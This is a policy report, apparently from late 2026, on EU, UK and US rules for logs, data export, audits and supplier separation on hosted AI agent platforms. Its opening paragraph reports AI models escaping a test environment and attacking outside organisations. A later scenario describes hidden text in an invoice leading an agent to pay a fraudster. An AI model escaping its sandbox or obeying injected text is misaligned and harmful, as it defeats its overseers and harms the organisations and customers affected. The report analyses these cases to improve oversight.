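The first major test may concern the providers' own agents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could start in December or slip to January. The Commission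 said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters for oversight because no customer was involved, so only the provider was watching the agent when it escaped.

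### Does the Data Act help a customer leave?

The EU Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch to another provider or to their own computers. Suppose a customer gives notice on 1 March 2027. The notice period can last at most two months, until 1 May. The old provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, until 31 May, and must keep the data available for at least another 30 days, until 30 June. If a 30-day move is technically unfeasible, the provider can justify taking up to seven months.

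Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge customers no more for switching than it costs the provider, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. The ban will barely change the cost of moving the invoice agent, which is nearly all staff time. The Act still lets providers charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, since these aren't switching charges.

The interoperability rules vary by type of service. A provider of basic infrastructure, such as processing and storage, must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results on the new service. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow any common standards that the EU has adopted for their type of service. Where no such standard exists, they must export the data in a commonly used, machine-readable format. An export that meets this requirement could still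 be of little use on the new platform.

#### Is a managed agent platform covered?

The Act's definition of a data processing service requires on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". A managed agent platform seems to fit because it starts sandboxes when a customer needs them, stores the customer's data and may charge by the hour. The recitals also mention software and development platforms that customers use over the internet, as well as rented machines.

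A provider whose service only answers calls to a model could reasonably reply that its customers are buying the model's answers and never configure the computers that produce them. That argument is weak for a platform that also runs customers' tools and stores their sessions.

The provider might also rely on an exemption for non-production versions that customers test and evaluate for a limited time. Claude Managed Agents is still in beta, but the beta label alone probably shouldn't remove customers' rights when they pay for a service and run real work on it. Another exemption relaxes some duties for custom-built services, but it wouldn't normally cover a standard platform with different settings for each customer.

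#### Which data must the provider export?

"Exportable data" means the inputs, outputs and metadata that a customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. It excludes material protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. Customers can also take "digital assets" that they have an independent right to use. According to the recitals, these can include settings and access rights.

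| Item | Argument for export | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, prompts and answers | They are inputs and outputs | Little, unless they contain someone else's protected material |
| Session history and approvals | The customer's use generated them | Some fields may reveal how the platform works |
| The €10,000 limit and other settings | The customer wrote them and can use them elsewhere | The software that enforces them belongs to the provider |
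| Hidden reasoning | The customer's request produced it, and the customer paid for it | Competitors could use it to learn how the model works |
| The provider's safety classifiers | Their decisions affected the customer's work | The classifiers themselves are the provider's property |

The first three items should mostly be exportable. The provider has a serious trade-secret argument for withholding hidden reasoning, but the Act doesn't let it use exclusions for internal data to impede or delay a switch. A safety classifier's decisions, such as blocking an answer, are easier to export than the classifier itself. The contract must list what the customer can take and what the provider excludes, so the manufacturer can check before it signs.

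These rights take effect when a customer decides to switch, so they offer less protection to a customer whose provider retires a product, as OpenAI did with its Assistants API.

The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not amend the Data Act. But SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission published a separate package on data and cybersecurity when it proposed those changes. As proposed in November 2025, that package would relax the Data Act's switching rules for some customised services and smaller providers, but only under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Frontier and Claude Managed Agents launched in 2026, so the package would do little to change their customers' rights.

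### Stronger rights for banks

A bank can demand much more from the same provider. Suppose the manufacturer's bank uses a hosted agent to screen payments for fraud. Under DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, a contract for technology that supports a "critical or important function" must let the bank, its chosen auditor and its supervisor inspect and audit the provider. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The bank could use its audit rights to check the provider's token counts, which the manufacturer has no legal right to see.

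The bank also needs a documented, tested exit plan. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period so that the bank can move to another supplier or bring the work in-house. Before signing, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier too heavily. DORA comes closest of these laws to making a customer examine the risk of buying an agent's model and oversight from one company.

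DORA also lets European financial supervisors directly oversee "critical" technology suppliers. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also provides AI models, but it is under direct oversight because of the cloud services that banks buy from it. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, that list lets supervisors directly oversee Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic.

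In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then make the supplier test its resilience, report incidents and plan for the end of a service, including the return of customers' data. Banks' own audit and exit rights come mainly from separate outsourcing rules. A year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies that the financial sector depends on.

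### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

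The commitments could still help, because six companies will have promised an outside audit by the same date, and any company that backs out will have to explain itself to its customers and the White House. Breaking a public promise can also create problems under US consumer law if the promise misled buyers. But the Accord doesn't give the manufacturer a right to see an audit report or have its own agent examined. The companies also hire the auditors, so the Accord leaves in place the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

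### What none of these rules requires

Under these instruments, a single company may still supply an agent's model, run all four oversight functions and sell the tests of how well they work, without having to separate those businesses. DORA requires a bank to consider its dependence on one supplier but allows that dependence.

The rules also do little to ensure that evidence is reliable. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident. They find a similar gap in the AI Act's rules for assessing high-risk systems before sale, which cover who carries out the assessment but not whether the assessor's AI shares the audited system's weaknesses.

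These instruments also don't require an independent meter for hidden reasoning, a common record of who approved an agent's action, or a general warning to customers when a provider discovers that its logs missed events. A large bank may be able to negotiate some of these protections. The manufacturer, whose agent probably isn't high-risk and costs about $30 a night, will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract.

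## Which policy options would help, and at what cost?

Suppose the invoice agent sends the €6,500 packaging payment to the new bank account without waiting for the finance manager, and the account belongs to a fraudster. The provider's guardrail may have failed to load, an administrator may have deleted the rule about new accounts, or text hidden in the invoice may have led the agent to mark the account as already on file. The manufacturer wants to know which of these happened, and it may also want to change providers. Some policies would help with only one of these aims.

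The table compares six options with leaving the matter to the market. Separation has two rows because its two forms have very different effects.

| Option | Coverage of logs | Detecting tampering | Conflicts of interest | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | Improves where large customers ask | Little change | Little change | Falls for tools, less for oversight |
| Duty to export complete logs | Better, if the rule defines "complete" | Better, if exports are regular | No change | Somewhat lower |
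| Right to use one's own oversight systems | Better for actions outside the provider | Better, by comparing records | Reduced for the parts the customer runs | Much lower |
| Auditors the provider doesn't choose or pay | Finds some gaps | Finds some changes | Much reduced | No change |
| Separation by internal walls | No change | Little change | Slightly reduced | No change |
| Separation by ownership | No change | Somewhat better | Reduced, but new ones appear | Lower when only the model changes |
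| Designation as a critical supplier | Little change | Little change | Little change | Somewhat lower for financial firms |
| Procurement rules | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Lower for buyers with bargaining power |

### Leaving it to the market

Competition has already brought improvements. In 2026 Anthropic added session transcripts and a self-hosted version of its platform. Forrester considers vendor-neutral control planes "inevitable". Waiting adds no compliance costs and gives formats time to improve.

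But customers can only demand what they know is missing, and most of Microsoft's customers couldn't have known that Copilot's log had gaps. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents towards their own interests, and finds no requirement to disclose such conflicts of interest to customers.

Portability is improving slowly. The Data Transfer Initiative works with service providers on tools for moving personal data. According to its *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), chat histories have a known location, but the data that customises an agent could be in several places. It calls progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete".

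Having auditors publish the three independence grades that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose would help, would cost little and needs no new law. Large buyers could already insist on it, though a manufacturer that spends $30 a night probably couldn't.

### A duty to export complete logs

The most detailed proposal for exports is a draft clause for AI purchases, circulated in March 2026 by the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for US federal agencies. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let agencies export all their data in open formats such as JSON, complete enough for another system to rebuild it. It would also require suppliers to provide an audit trail that summarised an agent's intermediate steps, including which model handled a request and why.

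A revised draft in June kept the portability rules and barred suppliers from imposing "additional costs" that materially impaired a move. Both drafts treated logs as government data but excluded technical data such as token counts, so neither would have been much help to an agency checking its bill.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies might have to take integrated products apart and reveal trade secrets in the exported metadata. It wants the clause to let suppliers use their standard export tools and charge for anything more.

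The June draft partly addresses concerns about trade secrets by exempting them, along with source code and model weights, from disclosure (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Accepting any standard export tool would be riskier, because such tools can omit the most important data. OpenAI's sample script for the Assistants API, for example, copied messages but not the records of what an assistant did between them. A fairer rule would make a defined set of fields free to export and let suppliers charge for custom work.

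That set of fields needs a common format, which doesn't exist yet. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes one with required fields for an agent's identity, actions and outcomes, but it is still an Internet-Draft. A law could name the required fields now and leave the technical format to a standard that is easier to update.

The timing of exports matters as much as their contents. If the manufacturer receives its logs every night, it can compare Monday's copy with a version the provider produces after the fraud. An export that the provider owes only when a customer leaves would come too late for that comparison.

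More copies also mean more private data to protect. The International Center for Law & Economics describes a hospital that uses an agent to process insurance claims. The hospital needs detailed logs to catch prompt injections and billing errors, but those logs can contain health information that privacy law requires it to minimise. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting tamper-evident storage to the most important records. For the invoice agent, these could be payments, approvals and rule changes.

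In the EU, national authorities could enforce an export requirement alongside the Data Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would most likely enforce it. But exports alone wouldn't make leaving worthwhile for the manufacturer. Three years of savings from the cheaper rival are worth about $8,300. Even if exports removed all the work of moving logs and memory, the estimated cost of the move would fall only from $16,200 to $12,000, which is still more than the savings.

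### A right to use one's own oversight systems

If the manufacturer already had its own identity system, guardrails and log store, it could keep them when it changed providers. The move would then cost about $7,800, and the manufacturer would come out about $500 ahead before counting the cost of running those systems. That cost would almost certainly exceed $500 over the three years. Better evidence and control are stronger reasons to run them than the saving.

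Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a similar right for consumers. Large online platforms would have to let customers use an AI agent of their choice and could not favour their own agents. Agents would have to record their actions in real time and give users the records (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Agent providers would register with the FTC, and NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

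This bill wouldn't help the manufacturer, but a version covering business customers could require agent platforms to work with a customer's own identity system, guardrail server and log store. Telephone regulation offers a precedent. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes that a 1968 US ruling required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own devices, and that later rules let customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers.

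*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) makes a related proposal for an agent's memory. Users would choose a "hub" to hold their conversations and tool logs, and applications would connect to it through MCP. The proposal draws on open banking, which lets people share their account data with other services through secure connections.

Extra connections give attackers more ways in. Davis Wright Tremaine raises this concern about the access Warner's bill would require, and it applies here too. A guardrail server that reads every invoice would be a valuable target. Platforms should therefore be able to set security requirements for outside systems, as long as they apply the same requirements to their own.

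Enforcement could also be difficult. Goodman points out that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta, and that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. To spare small companies, Warner's draft bill covered only platforms with at least 50 million US customers. Agent platforms sell mainly to businesses and might never reach that number, so a version for business platforms would need a threshold based on revenue or usage.

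### Auditors whom the provider doesn't choose or pay

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators, large customers in sensitive industries, or a fund financed by a levy on AI companies could also pay. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence about how well they work, apart from a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment.

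A levy of only 0.1% on $1 billion of agent service sales would pay for a $1 million audit. If the provider passed on the whole levy, the manufacturer would pay about $11 a year. A flat audit fee would be much harder on small providers. For a company with $10 million in sales, even a $300,000 audit would take 3% of revenue.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle than the cost. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable AI. METR had roughly 21–50 employees and Apollo Research 15–20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If a law required thorough audits of every provider next year, many of those audits would probably be superficial.

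Random assignment also does less to protect independence when there are few auditors. If only four firms are qualified, each will expect to work with the same provider again and may not want to anger it. Fixed fees, repeat checks of a sample of findings, and a guaranteed right of access would reduce that pressure. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could enforce these rules, since it would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

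Under Warner's bill, an agent provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied with the law, though others could challenge that presumption. If providers chose and paid the certifiers, they would have a strong reason to look for lenient ones.

### Separating oversight from model sales

The milder form of separation puts oversight staff in a unit with its own managers, budget and bonuses. The staff who maintain the logs would then have less reason to protect sales. This would be fairly cheap, but both units would still share an owner. Customers couldn't see whether the separation worked, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to check it.

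A stricter rule would bar large model providers from owning oversight businesses. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in 2021, would similarly have barred the largest US online platforms from owning businesses that created certain conflicts of interest. Competition authorities would have enforced the ban, but the bill never became law.

Separate ownership would make it easier to change models, since the oversight company could keep the same policies and records. It would also remove the model provider's control over reports on its own model. But it could create new conflicts. After the fraudulent payment, the guardrail company and the model provider would each have a reason to blame the other's product.

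The rule could also sacrifice the benefits of integration. A provider can test a new model and harness together, fix both at once, and notice the same attack across many customers. Separate companies would need contracts and secure connections to do this, and small customers would have to manage another supplier. Some metering would also have to stay with the model provider. Many agent platforms are less than a year old, so a forced sale would be premature unless milder measures failed.

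### Designating critical suppliers

In July 2026, the UK Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The financial regulators now oversee all four, but the first group didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that oversight covers only the services a company provides to the financial sector. The manufacturer's bank may benefit, but the manufacturer gains no right to inspect a log or recover its €6,500. Customers might also mistake designation for official approval and rely even more on the same few suppliers.

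A less obvious benefit is better information for regulators. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) reports that from 2027, financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on. If firms have to list the suppliers of an agent's model, hosting and oversight separately, regulators could finally measure how often one company supplies all three, at least in finance.

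### What large buyers can require

Procurement can bring change sooner than legislation. GSA issued its revised clause on 1 October, before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The March draft shows how much a large buyer can ask for. It would let agencies run their own automated tests on the live system at any time and require suppliers to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. Suppliers would also have to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' access to a major new model before replacing the old one. A manufacturer with those rights could rerun its planted invoices before each change.

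But government contractors often don't control the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says the major model providers offer standard terms that its members can't negotiate. A contractor could therefore promise complete logs and then be unable to get them from the provider. The coalition suggests that GSA itself negotiate with the providers and publish a list of those that accept its terms. This seems sensible, since GSA has far more bargaining power than a small contractor.

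The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, warned that the June draft's duty to report any "material change" could cover routine updates that happen many times a day. It also feared that an exemption for common commercial products might exempt ChatGPT but not a small company's specialised model. GSA could avoid this by basing the duties on the sensitivity of the data and the agent's powers rather than on how common the product is.

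Procurement clauses can also combine useful rules with unrelated, disputed ones. Both drafts required politically neutral AI, and contractors objected that the government could end a contract over vague standards. Portability terms would be safer in a separate clause that could survive changes in political priorities.

Insurers could influence companies that don't sell to the government. An insurer might charge the manufacturer less if an independent log recorded every payment, or refuse to cover fraud without one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require their frontier AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and they may exclude a risk rather than pay to study it.

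### Finding out who was at fault

The value of each option after the fraud depends on which record the manufacturer needs.

| Possible cause | Useful record | Options that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's guardrail didn't load | The configuration that was actually running | Regular exports that include configuration, or an auditor with access to the provider |
| An administrator deleted the rule | The change, its time and the administrator's name | Regular exports, or the manufacturer's own policy store |
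| Hidden text misled the agent | The full invoice and payment request | The manufacturer's own log store, or regular exports with full content |
| Someone altered the provider's log afterwards | An earlier copy outside the provider | Regular exports, or the manufacturer's own log store |

The manufacturer's own guardrail could have prevented the loss by checking the account against the supplier list and holding the payment. The manufacturer's log store would record what reached the payment tool, but not why the provider's guardrail had allowed it.

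An independent auditor could answer that second question, but nobody would pay for a $1 million audit over one €6,500 payment. A complaints system would make more sense, because if dozens of customers reported that the same guardrail had failed, the auditor could examine the provider's records once and tell them all what it found.

Requiring providers to export data only when a customer leaves would mainly help the manufacturer switch providers. Separate ownership would make it easier to change models later, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone had recorded the cause. Designation wouldn't help a manufacturer change models or ensure that the cause was recorded. Procurement terms would help only if they were already in the manufacturer's contract, or if the provider had extended them to all customers, as Microsoft did with some logs after the 2023 email breach.

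### Options that work together

Regular exports and a customer's own log store overlap, because both keep a copy of the logs outside the provider. Using both is still worthwhile for important actions, because comparing them can reveal gaps in either. For low-risk work, such as drafting replies to suppliers, one may be enough.

Independent auditors can check what neither copy shows, including whether the export is complete and whether charges for hidden reasoning are accurate. A common format would speed up their work, which matters while there are so few auditors. This combination should solve more problems than breaking up companies and would be easier to reverse if it went badly.

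Separate ownership partly duplicates independent audits, since both are meant to stop a provider from judging its own work. But internal walls need auditors to confirm that they exist in practice. Many banks already have audit and exit rights under other rules, so designation adds little for them unless several banks depend on the same supplier.

GSA's clause and a general export duty would overlap for federal agencies. The clause could still come first as a trial, in which an agency moves one working agent to another platform and publishes which records and controls failed. Legislators could then use the results to write a duty that covers customers too small to negotiate and sets lighter requirements for small providers.
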